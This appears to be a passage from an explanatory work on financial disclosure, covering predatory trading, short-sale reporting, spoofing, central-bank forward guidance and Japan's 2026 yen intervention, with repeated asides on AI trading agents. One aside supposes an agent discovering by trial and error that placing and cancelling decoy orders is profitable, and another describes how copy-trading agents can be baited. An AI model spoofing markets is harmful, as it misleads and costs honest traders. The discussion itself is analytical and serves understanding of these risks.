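In the paper's main example, a distressed fund and a healthy rival each own 8 shares, the price is $116, and each share that either sells lowers the price by $1. If the fund could sell in secret, the price would fall to $108 and the fund would raise $896. But the rival knows about the sale and sells its own 8 shares at the same time, so the price falls to $100 and the fund raises only $864. The rival then buys 10 shares, the most it can hold, as the price recovers to $110. It ends up $32 better off than if it had waited and bought two more shares at the end, and the fund loses the same amount.

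The damage can spread, because the lower price may push other funds' wealth below the level at which they too have to sell. Brunnermeier and Pedersen mention evidence that traders in Chicago exploited what they knew about the positions of Long-Term Capital Management, a giant hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998.

Disclosing a trading rule can be as dangerous for a trader as disclosing a position. Before the stock market crash of October 1987, many institutions used portfolio insurance, a strategy that sells automatically when prices fall. An official inquiry found that other institutions had sold because they expected this selling. Brunnermeier and Pedersen conclude that a fund should keep its risk rules confidential and flexible. An AI agent with a fixed instruction to sell everything after a 10% loss faces the same risk as a portfolio insurer, and publishing the instruction would let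 rivals know how far they need to push the price down to trigger the sale.

Predation is worst when there are few predators. With many, each one hurries to buy back before the others do, and the price overshoots less. Brunnermeier and Pedersen therefore recommend that if information about a large position has to come out, it should go to as many people as possible. This complicates the case for confidential disclosure, which works well if the regulator keeps the secret but very badly if the information leaks to a single trading firm. They also point out that delaying disclosure reduces the danger, as does publishing a portfolio's general characteristics instead of its positions.

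### Sunshine trading

Announcing a trade in advance, known as sunshine trading, sometimes makes it cheaper. One reason comes from the predation model. If the healthy traders have plenty of room to buy, they compete for the shares as soon as they hear of the sale, and the price rises.

Consider the case where one fund is in distress, *n* other traders are healthy, and every trader has the same limit and owns the same amount. The healthy traders buy immediately if each owns less than (*n* − 1)/*n* of its limit. Otherwise, they prey on the fund by selling first. A single healthy trader always does this, two do it if they each own at least half of their limit, and ten do it only if they each own at least nine-tenths.

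Admati and Pfleiderer (1991), in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*, studied a different reason, that announcing a trade can show the market that it isn't based on private information. Suppose a pension fund in Kyle's model has to sell 1,000 shares to pay pensions. The market makers can't tell this sale from an insider's, so they lower the price by $5, which costs the fund $5,000. If the fund announces the sale in advance and the market makers believe its explanation, they have no reason to lower the price. Announcing also gives buyers time to appear.

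Admati and Pfleiderer found that announcing trades usually lowers costs for those who do it, but the effect on everyone else is ambiguous. Under Kyle's formula, if enough noise traders announce their orders that the standard deviation of the unannounced noise orders falls from 1,000 shares to 500, the price moves twice as much for each unannounced share, so people who can't announce their trades pay more. But they may also gain if announcements bring more buyers and sellers to the market at the same time.

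A trader should consider announcing a trade if it reveals nothing about the asset's value, other traders can tell that it doesn't, and enough of them have the money to take the other side. An insider's trade doesn't meet the first condition because it is based on private information about value. A failing hedge fund's sales may meet the first condition but not the last, because the traders who could buy from it are often short of money in the same crisis. The agent that buys equal lots of shares every ten minutes might do well if it announced its whole order to many traders, but badly if only one rival saw it.

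An AI agent's log could help with the second test. A fund manager can only assert that a sale has nothing to do with bad news, but an agent's log can show an instruction to raise $1 million by Friday and no research on the company. This would be decent evidence about the agent but not about its owner, who could have known the bad news before writing the instruction.

### Short positions in public

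A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. If the price rises instead, the potential losses have no upper limit, and the short seller may have to buy at any price. Other traders can force this by buying first and pushing the price up. This is called a short squeeze, and it is a form of predation that works by buying instead of selling. Short sellers therefore have good reasons to hide their positions.

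The European Union has required short sellers with large positions to identify themselves publicly since November 2012. A trader whose net short position reaches 0.5% of a company's shares must publish its name and the size of the position, and update the figure each time the position crosses another 0.1%. Traders with smaller positions report only to the national regulator, starting at 0.1% of the company's shares (originally 0.2%).

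In *Flying Under the Radar*, Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic (2021) used confidential German data on short positions below the 0.5% disclosure threshold. They found that a sizeable share of short sellers stopped just below it. The rule thus limited short selling by traders who valued secrecy, and Jank and colleagues argue that this kept some bad news out of prices. The insider in Kyle's model can't avoid disclosure by trading less. Where a threshold exists, traders may respond to disclosure by trading less instead of adding noise to their trades.

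Short sellers still make this argument. *New research* (Knab, 2026) reports on a Copenhagen Economics study which found that naming short sellers deters informed trading, encourages herding and makes prices more volatile. The study recommends that the EU adopt Britain's system, which publishes short positions without names. Its findings deserve some caution because the hedge fund industry's association, MFA, commissioned it, but its claim about deterrence agrees with the German data.

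The best-known American case is Melvin Capital, a hedge fund that had bet against the video game retailer GameStop. American managers did not have to publish short positions, but their quarterly reports covered put options, which gain value when a share price falls. Melvin's report for September 2020 listed puts on 5.4 million GameStop shares. Users of the Reddit forum WallStreetBets noticed the fund's filings and discussed how to squeeze it. GameStop began January 2021 below $20 and closed at $347.51 on 27 January. Melvin lost 53% that month, needed $2.75 billion from other investors, and shut down the following year.

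Hiding Melvin's name might have spared Melvin some attention without preventing the GameStop squeeze. The filings gave the forum a specific fund to oppose, but the total number of shares sold short was also public, and it was larger than the number available to trade. Anyone could see that short sellers were vulnerable without knowing who they were. The SEC's staff later concluded that short sellers' purchases were a small part of the buying, and that enthusiasm for the stock had kept the price up.

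### Rule 13f-2

The SEC addresses the problem of short positions by combining confidentiality, aggregation and delay. Under Rule 13f-2, managers would report to the SEC in confidence, and the SEC would publish one total for each company without naming the managers (Regulatory and Compliance, *SEC Releases Statement on Short Sale and Securities Lending Rules Following Remand*, 2025). A manager would have to file Form SHO if its average short position in a listed company over a month reached $10 million or 2.5% of the shares. The form would be due 14 days after the end of the month, and the totals would be published a couple of weeks later.

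The rule remains law, but as of December 2026 managers do not yet have to comply with it. The SEC adopted it in October 2023, together with a rule on reporting loans of shares, and industry groups sued. Sidley's *Fifth Circuit Remands SEC's Securities Lending and Short Position Reporting Rules* (2025) reports that on 25 August 2025 a federal appeals court sent both rules back to the SEC to consider their combined economic impact, but did not strike them down. The court rejected the broader argument that the SEC lacked authority to make them, as the National Law Review noted. In December 2025, the SEC excused managers from reporting until January 2028. Morgan Lewis' *Short Sale Reporting on Form SHO Compliance Date Further Extended to 2028* (2025) gives 14 February 2028 as the new deadline for the first filings. The SEC may amend the rule before then.

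If the rule does take effect, it should avoid the behaviour seen in Germany, because crossing the threshold would not make a trader's name public. It would do less to prevent squeezes, because a large short total can attract buyers who want to hurt short sellers in general, and managers would still have to publish their put options. The SEC would learn who was short only weeks later, soon enough to investigate but too late to intervene in a squeeze like GameStop's.

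Regulators are making the same distinction elsewhere between information for the public and information only they see. Securities Lawyer 101 describes a May 2026 proposal by FINRA, which oversees American brokers, to improve the short-selling totals it publishes and to collect new reports on undelivered shares solely for its own use.

### Spoofing and planted signals

The insider who adds random trades to a public record misleads its readers, but Huddart and colleagues distinguish this from manipulation. The market makers in their model know that part of every trade is noise and allow for it, so their prices are right on average. A public record is more dangerous when its readers don't allow for the noise.

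Many traders use an exchange's order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell that are waiting for a match, as a guide to where the price is going. Spoofing exploits this. A spoofer who wants to sell places large orders to buy, waits for others to raise their bids, sells to them, and cancels the large orders before anyone can accept them. American law has expressly banned spoofing since 2010. It defines the offence by the trader's intention to cancel, which is hard to prove from the orders alone because honest traders cancel orders all the time. In the case that led to the first criminal conviction, in 2015, a programmer testified that the trader, Michael Coscia, had asked for software whose orders would work like decoys. If someone gave an AI agent such an instruction, the agent's log would contain it, but there might be no instruction to find if the agent had discovered by trial and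 error that placing and cancelling orders was profitable.

In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman (2017) simulated a market with two types of ordinary trader. One type ignores the order book and relies on its own estimate of value. The other uses recent orders and trades to estimate how likely an offer at each price is to succeed, and chooses the offer with the highest expected gain. Learning from the order book was profitable in a range of markets without a spoofer. Wang and Wellman then added a spoofer who kept large buy orders just below the best existing bid, where they looked like demand but were rarely filled. The learning traders raised their estimates, and the price rose.

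The simulation also let traders change strategy once they faced a spoofer. Fewer of them used the order book, and the total gains from trade generally fell. But in most of the markets, some traders kept using the order book because it was still informative enough to be worth reading, so spoofing continued to work. The harm fell partly on honest traders, who either believed false orders or gave up useful information to avoid them.

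Publishing less can help here too. In *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2018) tested an exchange that hides the best few prices on each side of the order book. This weakens the spoofer's signal, but it also takes information from everybody else, and it helped only under some conditions. A spoofer could place test orders to find out what the exchange was hiding, but the cost and risk outweighed the gain.

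Orders are easy to fake because cancelling them is nearly free. Completed trades cost more, but they can mislead an AI agent that learns from other traders' public records. If an agent copies a successful blockchain wallet, the wallet's owner can buy a token, wait for the agent to buy it too, and sell at the higher price. In the pool of 100 A and 100 B, an owner who spends 5 A before an agent spends 10 A makes 0.97 A, the same as the sandwich trader. The owner's purchase causes the agent's order, so the owner doesn't need to predict it. Building a successful record needn't be expensive either, because someone with a hundred wallets can trade at random in all of them and advertise the luckiest.

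Operators therefore have reason to be careful about what their agents read as well as what they publish. The CoinAlg Bind concerns a fund whose own strategy leaks, but a fund with a private strategy can still lose money if outsiders know that it reacts to a public signal and can produce that signal cheaply. An agent could give less weight to records that cost little to fake. It could also wait before acting on them, so that a manipulator has to hold the position for longer and risk a price change.

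Catching a manipulator requires a more detailed record than any of the public ones described here. Monthly totals of short positions would not reveal spoofing, and even a complete list of finished trades would omit the cancelled orders that misled other traders. A regulator needs to see every order, when it was placed and by whom, including orders placed through different accounts. Most of that would be unsafe to publish immediately, since predatory traders could see who was trying to sell.

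## Forward guidance: announcements meant to do the work

Forward guidance is a central bank's public statement about its future interest rates, usually meant to get investors to act before the bank does. If they expect the bank to keep rates low, they buy bonds now, which makes long-term borrowing cheaper. A fund, by contrast, loses money when rivals trade ahead of it.

### How an announcement moves long-term rates

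The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, steers the rate banks charge each other for overnight loans. Companies and home buyers borrow for years, so they care more about long-term rates. *Measuring the Effect of the Zero Lower Bound* (Swanson and Williams, 2013) uses a simple model in which the yield on a long-term bond depends on the overnight rates investors expect over the bond's life, plus a premium that varies with its length.

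Suppose investors expect the overnight rate to be 0% this year, to rise by one percentage point a year until it reaches 4%, and then to stay there. The bank announces that it will keep the rate at 0% for an extra year, and investors push the whole path back by a year. If the premium is zero, each yield is just the average of the expected rates:

| Bond | Yield before | Yield after |
|---|---|---|
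| Two-year | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Five-year | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Ten-year | 3.0% | 2.6% |

The overnight rate stays the same, but everyone who borrows for two years or more pays less. Forward guidance is most useful when the overnight rate is already near zero and the central bank can hardly cut it, as in America from December 2008. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Unconventional Monetary Policy*, economists before the financial crisis agreed almost unanimously that a central bank could get around this limit, except in extreme cases, if it could credibly commit to its future rates.

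### Forecasts and promises

Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, distinguish two kinds of guidance. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, is a forecast of the economy and the central bank's likely response. Odyssean guidance is a promise by which the bank tries to bind itself, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song.

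A central bank's announcement can have opposite effects depending on how people interpret it. If a firm takes "We expect rates to stay at zero until late 2014" to mean that the economy will be weak until then, it may put off building a factory. If the firm thinks the bank will keep rates at zero even after the economy recovers, it has a reason to build now.

Professional forecasters seem to have treated the Fed's statements largely as forecasts. Campbell and colleagues found that when statements from February 1994 to June 2007 led investors to expect higher interest rates, forecasters predicted less unemployment and more inflation. Higher rates normally slow the economy, which raises unemployment and lowers inflation, so the forecasters presumably thought the Fed knew something good about the economy that they didn't.

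Promises are harder to make believable. Suppose a promise to keep rates at zero for a year after the recovery does 10 units of good during the slump, by encouraging spending, and 4 units of harm later, by causing too much inflation. Making and keeping the promise does 6 units of net good. But by the time the recovery comes, the bank already has the benefit, and it can avoid the harm by raising rates. Investors who expect this don't believe the promise, so the bank never gets the benefit. As Campbell and colleagues point out, a central bank has only its reputation to hold it to its word. In this example, it will keep the promise if the loss of trust from breaking it would do more than 4 units of harm.

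A central bank can reduce the later harm by attaching conditions to its guidance. Charles Evans, a co-author of the paper and then head of the Chicago Fed, proposed keeping the rate at zero until either unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. The paper's simulations suggest that a credible rule of this kind could limit inflation if spending recovered early.

### The Fed names a date

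On 9 August 2011, the Federal Reserve tied its near-zero interest rate to a date for the first time. Its *FOMC statement* (2011) predicted that economic conditions would probably warrant exceptionally low rates "at least through mid-2013". Earlier statements had said "an extended period". Three of the ten voters dissented because they preferred the old wording.

Swanson and Williams report that the two-year Treasury yield fell by 0.08 percentage points in response, and the five- and ten-year yields by 0.20 each. In normal times, moving yields that much would take a surprise change of about one percentage point in the overnight rate.

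Most of the fall in the ten-year yield can't have come directly from the two years that the statement covered. A drop of 0.08 in the two-year yield takes 0.16 off the combined rates for those two years, while a drop of 0.20 in the ten-year yield takes 2.0 off the ten-year total. More than nine-tenths of the change therefore came from later years. Investors may have pushed back the whole path of rates, as in the example above, but they may also have become gloomier about the economy or keener to own safe bonds. The same statement described growth as considerably slower than the Fed had expected. Shareholders also seem to have been unsure how to interpret the statement. MPR News' *Fed to keep interest rate near zero for 2 years* (2011) reported that the Dow Jones share index fell by more than 176 points before closing 429 points up.

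The Fed worded its guidance as a forecast, but some evidence suggests that it also worked as a promise. *The effects of the Federal Reserve's date-based forward guidance* concludes that naming dates changed how investors thought the Fed would react to economic news. A later paper, *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), found that Odyssean guidance appears to have helped the economy from late 2011 onwards, although the Fed would have done better to follow a plain rule in the first years after the crisis. The Fed kept its rate near zero until December 2015, well past mid-2013, the first date it had named. But the economy was still weak enough in mid-2013 that the Fed probably wanted low rates anyway, so this doesn't show that it would have kept a painful promise.

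### A bond-buying programme that bought no bonds

In the summer of 2012, many investors feared that Italy or Spain might default or leave the euro. Such fears can bring about the outcome investors fear. For example, a government that must refinance €100 billion of debt and can afford €5 billion a year in interest would be able to pay the 3% that investors accept when they trust it, but not the 8% they demand when they don't. If a buyer with unlimited money announces that it will buy the bonds whenever the yield rises much above 3%, investors no longer need to fear that everyone else will sell, so they keep their bonds and the buyer may never have to buy any.

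The European Central Bank (ECB) can create euros, so it could make such an offer. On 26 July 2012 its president, Mario Draghi, said in London that, within its mandate, the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September it set out a programme called Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), under which it could buy unlimited amounts of short-term government bonds from countries that accepted conditions on their economic policies. *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of the OMT Announcements* (Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza, 2016) found that the announcements lowered two-year yields in Italy and Spain by about two percentage points and left those in Germany and France unchanged. This suggests that the programme calmed fears about particular countries, since a general expectation of lower interest rates would have moved German yields too.

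The ECB bought nothing under the programme, which Draghi's successor, Christine Lagarde, said in December 2019 "was never used" (Mehta 2019, *Former ECB Head Draghi*). A log of the bank's purchases would have been blank, even though the programme was one of the most effective interventions of the crisis. It also had to be public to work. Some governments intervene in currency markets in secret, but a secret willingness to buy Italian bonds would have reassured nobody. The ECB did keep secret the yield at which it would start buying, which made it harder for traders to push yields up to that level and then sell to the bank.

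### The taper tantrum

An announcement can also take effect too early. In 2013 the Fed was buying $85 billion of bonds a month to hold down long-term rates. On 22 May its chairman, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that the Fed might slow, or "taper", the purchases within its next few meetings if the economy kept improving. The ten-year Treasury yield rose from about 2% to nearly 3% by early September. The currencies of India, Indonesia, Brazil and several other countries fell sharply as investors pulled money out.

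The Fed had not yet reduced its purchases. It surprised investors in September by leaving the purchases unchanged, and it began to taper only in January 2014.

Bernanke had given a conditional forecast about bond purchases, and he stressed that higher overnight rates were still a long way off. Many investors nevertheless seem to have inferred that rate increases would come sooner too. Better economic news may explain part of the rise in yields, but it is unlikely to explain most of such a quick change. An AI agent that supports the price of an asset would face the same difficulty if its log showed that it was considering ending its purchases, because other holders would want to sell while the agent was still buying.

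### Too much attention to public news

Investors listen to a central bank partly because they know that other investors are listening. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) shows when this does harm. In its model, each person must guess an unknown quantity, such as the strength of the economy, from public news and private information. The public news has precision α and the private information has precision β, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. People want their guesses to be both accurate and close to everyone else's, and the strength of the second wish is *r*, which lies between 0 and 1.

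Someone who cared only about accuracy would give the public news a weight of α/(α+β). In the model's only equilibrium, people give it a larger weight, α/(α+β(1−*r*)), because they also use it to predict what other people are likely to guess. If α is 1, β is 10 and *r* is 0.75, they give it a weight of 1/(1+2.5), or 0.29, compared with 1/11, or 0.09, if they cared only about accuracy.

A mistake in the public news then finds its way into everybody's guess. The average squared error is (α+β(1−*r*)²)/(α+β(1−*r*))². With β and *r* as before:

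| Precision of public news (α) | Weight people give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no news) | 0 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.068 |

Publishing news with a precision of 1 makes the error a third larger than publishing nothing, even though nobody is being irrational.

The result made some economists more wary of central bank openness, but Svensson (2006), in a reply also called *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model mostly supports openness. Slightly better public news does harm only if α/β is less than (2*r*−1)(1−*r*), which is at most one eighth. That maximum occurs when *r* is 0.75, so the example above uses the value of *r* that is worst for openness, and public news that is only a tenth as precise as private information. A central bank employs far more people to study the economy than any one investor does, so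 it would be strange if its information were eight times as noisy.

The limit of one eighth applies to small improvements in news that the bank already publishes. For some news to be better than none, its precision must meet a higher threshold, which Svensson gives as β(2*r*−1). In the example this is 5, or half the precision of private information. A central bank's news should normally meet that threshold too, and the bank can't stop all other public news in any case.

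In their reply to Svensson, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted his conclusions but added a case in which the bank and the public partly believe the same mistaken story. The bank can publish an independent estimate, or one that is twice as precise but includes some of the shared mistake. With *r* at 0.5, the more precise estimate raises the average squared error from 0.35 to 0.39, because it repeats a mistake people have already made. In the version Svensson prefers, the shared story affects the bank less, and the more precise estimate helps. James and Lawler (2007) found in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* that the case against publishing becomes considerably stronger if the bank can also act directly on its information. But the original model assumes that agreement between people has no value for society, and models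 that drop this assumption can reach different conclusions.

The worry about overreaction is rather weak for forward guidance, because a central bank is the best source on its own intentions. It is stronger when the bank comments on, say, the right level of share prices, where Morris and Shin doubt that it knows better than anyone else. Similarly, the operator of a trading agent is a good source on the agent's policy but may know little about the market.

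### Prices that reflect the bank

Central banks also study bond and share prices to find out what investors know about the economy. If investors set those prices by guessing what the bank will do, the bank learns little from them. The economist Paul Samuelson compared a central bank in this position to a monkey reacting to its reflection in a mirror for the first time.

Morris and Shin (2018), in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*, call this the reflection problem. In their model, the bank sets its policy as a weighted average of a market signal and its own private evidence, such as unpublished surveys. Traders want to match the bank's policy, and they have private information as well as the conventional wisdom of the day. The more the bank relies on the market, the more each trader needs to know what other traders think, and the more they all fall back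 on the conventional wisdom. In the paper's numerical example, traders care only about matching the bank. The errors in the last column follow from the model's equations:

| Bank's weight on the market | Traders' weight on their own information | Bank's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

A bank that takes the traders' behaviour as given chooses a weight of 0.71. A bank that can commit to a rule in advance allows for their reaction and chooses 0.63. The difference in accuracy is small, so the example is mainly a warning against following the market completely. If the bank did that, the traders would disregard their own information, and the bank would do just as well without following them at all.

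Something like this may have happened with inflation swaps, contracts whose price is supposed to reflect the inflation investors expect. After 2014, swap prices began to move in step with ordinary bond yields. One explanation is that investors knew central banks watched swap prices, so when those prices fell, investors expected easier policy and bought bonds. Morris and Shin describe this as a type of front-running, though they leave open how much of the pattern had other causes.

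The problem also arises for governments that use share prices to decide which companies to rescue. *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015) showed that a government should sometimes commit to rely less on prices, so that they stay informative. The speculators in the paper's model dislike risk. If the government acts on its own information, a rescue cushions them against bad news that isn't reflected in the price, so they bet more on what they know. A government that only follows the price doesn't provide this cushion. An earlier version of the paper (Bond and Goldstein, 2011) also found that publishing the government's goals makes prices more informative, while publishing its data about the company makes them less so, because the speculators lose their advantage. If the government's policy is to shut weak companies instead of saving them,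 relying more on prices makes prices more informative.

This gives central banks a reason to say less, as the Fed has recently done. In June 2026 its new chair, Kevin Warsh, removed forward guidance from the statement it publishes after each meeting, saying that guidance "isn't the business we should be in" (Fortune, 2026). He also declined to submit his own projection of interest rates and began a review of the Fed's communications (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*). One aim is for market prices to give officials clearer signals, according to the news digest *Warsh Ends Forward Guidance and Trims Fed Statements* (Particle.news). Analysts warn in *Warsh's gamble* (Investment Executive) that share and bond prices could swing more and that borrowing rates might rise. It will be hard to tell whether prices have become more informative or only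 more volatile.

### What an AI agent's promise would need

Suppose an AI agent manages a reserve fund for a token meant to be worth one dollar, and announces that it will buy any token offered at 99 cents. If holders believe this, they have no reason to rush to sell, and the agent, like the ECB, may never spend anything. Unlike the ECB, the agent can't create the money it promises to spend, so the fund has to be large enough to buy every token that holders might sell in a panic. Holders also need to believe that the agent will actually use the fund to buy them.

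The policy has to stay fixed for as long as the promise lasts. An agent's behaviour depends on its underlying model, its instructions and its tools, and the operator can change any of these overnight. A routine model upgrade might unintentionally change how the agent reacts to a panic. The operator would have to freeze the relevant parts, or put the purchase rule in a separate program that the agent can't override. Freezing a policy is risky if circumstances change, so it would be sensible to state exceptions at the start, as Evans did with his thresholds for unemployment and inflation.

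Outsiders also need a way to check that the agent is running the policy its operator announced. Past logs are of limited use because the policy concerns a panic that may never have happened before. An AI agent is easier to test than a central bank, since an auditor can run a copy of it through a thousand simulated panics. This is good evidence only if the copy behaves in a simulation as the agent would in reality. The auditor also has to know that the tested version is the one in use. The operator could publish a cryptographic commitment to the agent's files, a code that doesn't reveal their contents but can later show whether anyone has altered them. An inspector with access to the live system could then check its files against this code.

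Finally, breaking the promise has to cost more than keeping it. If the agent could save $4 million in a panic by refusing to buy, its operator should stand to lose more than $4 million if it refuses. Reputation may be enough for a large company with many customers, but an operator who can launch a new agent under a new name next week has little to lose. That operator could lock a deposit in a smart contract that pays the token holders if the price falls to 99 cents and the agent doesn't buy. This works because a program can check both conditions. It would work much less well for a promise to lend to "any sound borrower", because someone would have to decide who was sound. AI traders can also learn from a firm promise exactly what the agent will do, and some of them may be able to exploit that.

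## Yen purchases and emergency bank loans: disclosure after a delay

A central bank can sometimes calm investors by announcing purchases it never has to make. When a government does buy something, for example its own currency, it has to choose how soon to disclose the purchases. Japan bought a record ¥15.4 trillion on three days in July and August 2026, and disclosed the details in stages over more than three months.

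### Japan's purchases of yen

On 23 July 2026, one dollar bought 163.99 yen. The yen was at its weakest for almost 40 years, which made oil and other imports expensive in Japan. On 30 July it strengthened by nearly 5 yen to the dollar in less than an hour. The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, would not say whether the government had intervened, but a government source confirmed that it had, according to Xinhua's *Japan intervenes in foreign exchange market to prop up yen* (2026).

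| Date | What officials disclosed | Yen per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Nothing | Briefly below 158 |
| 31 July | No comment, apart from the unnamed source | 157.6 late in New York |
| 3 August | The joint purchase with America on 31 July | 155.20 |
| 28 August | A total of ¥15.4 trillion since 30 July, without dates | About 159 |
| 9 November | The amount bought on each day | About 158 |

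America's part in the operation leaked before it was official. News On Japan's *Yen Surges Into 157 Range as Japan Leaves Coordinated Intervention Option Open* reported that Japan's top currency official, Atsushi Mimura, had hinted at American help beyond "mere moral support". On 31 July the US Treasury warned several banks that it might buy yen, and Reuters reported this that morning. About two hours later, a photographer at a cabinet meeting photographed Treasury secretary Scott Bessent's to-do list. According to ARY News' *Bessent to do list* (2026), its only item was to buy $5–10 billion of yen. Setser's *Why the U.S. Intervened to Prop Up Japan's Yen* explains that the Treasury sold euros to pay for the purchase, and that America had last supported the yen in 1998.

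On 3 August both governments confirmed the joint purchase, but Katayama declined to say whether Japan was also buying that day. In November, Jiji Press' *(Update) Japan Bought Record 7.9 T. Yen in Forex Intervention July 30* (2026) reported daily figures showing that Japan bought ¥7.98 trillion on 30 July, ¥5.55 trillion on 31 July and ¥1.87 trillion on 3 August.

The delay only partly hid the size of interventions, because analysts can estimate it from the Bank of Japan's figures on government money. The Jerusalem Post's *Japan, US confirm joint yen-buying intervention, signal more action* gave an estimate of up to $59 billion for 30 July. The official figure, 14 weeks later, was about $50 billion.

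The yen's movements don't show whether the initial silence helped. The yen rose by more than 1% on 3 August after the two governments announced their joint purchase, but Japan was also buying secretly that day, so the announcement, the purchases or both could have caused the rise. The yen was strongest on 8 September, at about 152, when Japan had not bought any for five weeks. Higher interest rates make a currency more attractive to hold, and investors had recently seen a 65% chance that the Bank of Japan would raise rates that month, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Japan spent record $96.5 billion to support yen over past month* (2026).

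The yen then lost those gains. Xinhua's *Japan's record single-day yen intervention revealed in official Q3 data* (2026) attributed the fall to the persistent gap between American and Japanese interest rates. Xinhua's *Japan finance chief warns of decisive action as yen falls* (2026) reported that the yen was back at 160.90 to the dollar by 1 December. A fair test of delayed disclosure would compare this outcome with what would have happened if Japan had bought the same amounts on the same days but announced each purchase immediately.

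### When secrecy should matter

Economists disagree about how currency purchases work, and so about whether anyone needs to know about them. Chiu (2003) sets out the competing theories in *Transparency versus constructive ambiguity in foreign exchange intervention*.

According to the signalling theory, a purchase works because traders learn something from it about future policy. A government that spends ¥8 trillion on yen stands to lose money if the yen keeps falling, so its purchase is more convincing than a speech. Traders may infer that interest rates will rise if the purchase isn't enough. As with forward guidance, this works only if people find out about the purchase, and it stops working if the central bank never follows up.

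Anonymity can work better when a central bank wants to start a trend. Many traders follow recent price movements instead of studying the economy. When few people are trading, a surprise purchase can push the yen up, and these traders may buy because they expect the rise to continue. They are less likely to buy if they know the buyer is a central bank struggling against the rest of the market. Chiu mentions anecdotal evidence that some traders saw the Bank of Japan's appearance in the market as a last resort and a good opportunity to trade.

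Publicity makes no difference if purchases work by changing the supply of assets. When a central bank buys yen bonds and sells dollar bonds, investors are left with fewer yen assets and more dollar assets, and the yen may have to rise before they will accept the change. Purchases can also shrink the domestic money supply and so raise interest rates. Central banks often cancel this effect with a second transaction, which economists call sterilising the intervention. Chiu doubts that the change in asset supply has a large effect when purchases are sterilised, given the size of the currency market. In April 2001, traders exchanged $1.2 trillion of currency a day, about four-fifths of the $1.52 trillion that governments held in reserves.

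### How ten central banks chose

Chiu interviewed senior officials at ten central banks and found very different practices:

| Practice in the early 2000s | Central banks |
|---|---|
| Announced purchases as they happened or soon after | Canada, Hong Kong, Switzerland, the ECB and usually the United States |
| Published details early the next month | United Kingdom |
| Changed its policy on immediate confirmation, and published monthly totals and quarterly details | Japan |
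| Had no regular way of disclosing them | Australia, South Korea, Singapore |

The central banks that intervened most often tended to disclose least, perhaps because intervening often and openly would soon reveal their tactics. Singapore kept its currency within a secret band, and officials worried that speculators who identified the limits would attack them together.

Banks that decided case by case whether to make an operation visible usually did so when the market was already moving in the direction they wanted, and kept quiet when they expected to fail. Japan's announcement on 3 August 2026 fits this pattern, since the yen had already strengthened. The pattern makes the evidence harder to interpret, because open purchases would look more successful than secret ones even if openness had no effect.

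### Rules that traders worked out

Until 1995 the Bank of Canada intervened mechanically whenever the Canadian dollar left a narrow band. If the band ran from 1.19 to 1.20 Canadian dollars per American dollar and the rate reached 1.205, the Bank bought Canadian dollars according to a formula and moved the band to 1.195–1.205. It intervened on more than half of all business days. The Bank kept the formula secret, but traders inferred its tactics from its trades, much as a bot inferred the two-minute pattern of three blockchain wallets. Traders then learned nothing new from the Bank's purchases, and Murray and colleagues found in a 1996 study that the purchases did little to reduce volatility.

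In April 1995 the Bank widened the band and gave itself discretion to act earlier and more forcefully. After that, it intervened on only about 10% of days, but traders couldn't tell why it acted when it did. In August 1998 heavy purchases failed to stop the currency's fall, and the Bank had to raise interest rates by a full percentage point.

The next month Canada gave up mechanical intervention. It said it would intervene only when confidence in the currency was at risk, and would probably raise interest rates if intervention failed. It also promised to announce each operation as it began, though not the amount. These changes made its interventions harder to predict but more visible, both of which are desirable under the signalling theory. By 2003, when Chiu was writing, no serious crisis had tested the new policy.

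Hong Kong had trouble with a rule that was public from the start. Its monetary authority promises to keep the Hong Kong dollar close to a fixed rate against the US dollar. When people sell Hong Kong dollars, the authority buys them, which leaves less money in the banking system and raises interest rates. In 1997 and 1998, speculators borrowed Hong Kong dollars in advance and bet that share prices would fall. They then sold the currency, and the authority bought it as promised. Interest rates rose, share prices dropped, and the speculators profited from their bet on shares.

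In August 1998 the authorities unexpectedly bought shares, which disrupted the scheme. In September they changed the system so that interest rates would react less to sales of the currency. Chiu credits the surprise with helping to end the attack. She worked for the monetary authority, and conditions abroad also improved later that year, but her account of how speculators used the rule is still convincing.

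### Secret and open purchases compared

There is little direct evidence on secrecy. Chiu describes a study by Dominguez (1993) of intervention by the Federal Reserve and Germany's Bundesbank. After an international agreement to stabilise exchange rates in early 1987, purchases that the public knew about seem to have made daily exchange rates less volatile, while secret ones generally made them more volatile. But Hung (1997) argued that central banks may sometimes want more volatility, because it makes speculators less confident about betting that a currency will move in one direction. More volatility after a secret purchase therefore doesn't always mean that the purchase failed.

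*When is foreign exchange intervention effective?* (Fratzscher, Gloede and colleagues, 2018) used daily records from 33 central banks between 1995 and 2011. Twenty-three of the banks do not publish these records but gave them to the researchers. In countries with floating currencies, the exchange rate moved in the intended direction in just over 60% of episodes, compared with 48% in simulated episodes on days without intervention. The estimated chance of success rose to about 80% if the purchases were as large as 0.4% of GDP, followed the recent trend and moved the currency towards its longer-run average.

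The study also found that intervention is better at moving a floating currency when the authorities make it public and explain it. This is probably the best evidence for openness, but the study doesn't fully account for the possibility that central banks choose to be open when they expect to succeed. It also measures success over a short period. By its standard, Japan succeeded in 2026 because the yen rose while Japan was buying, even though most of the gain was gone by December.

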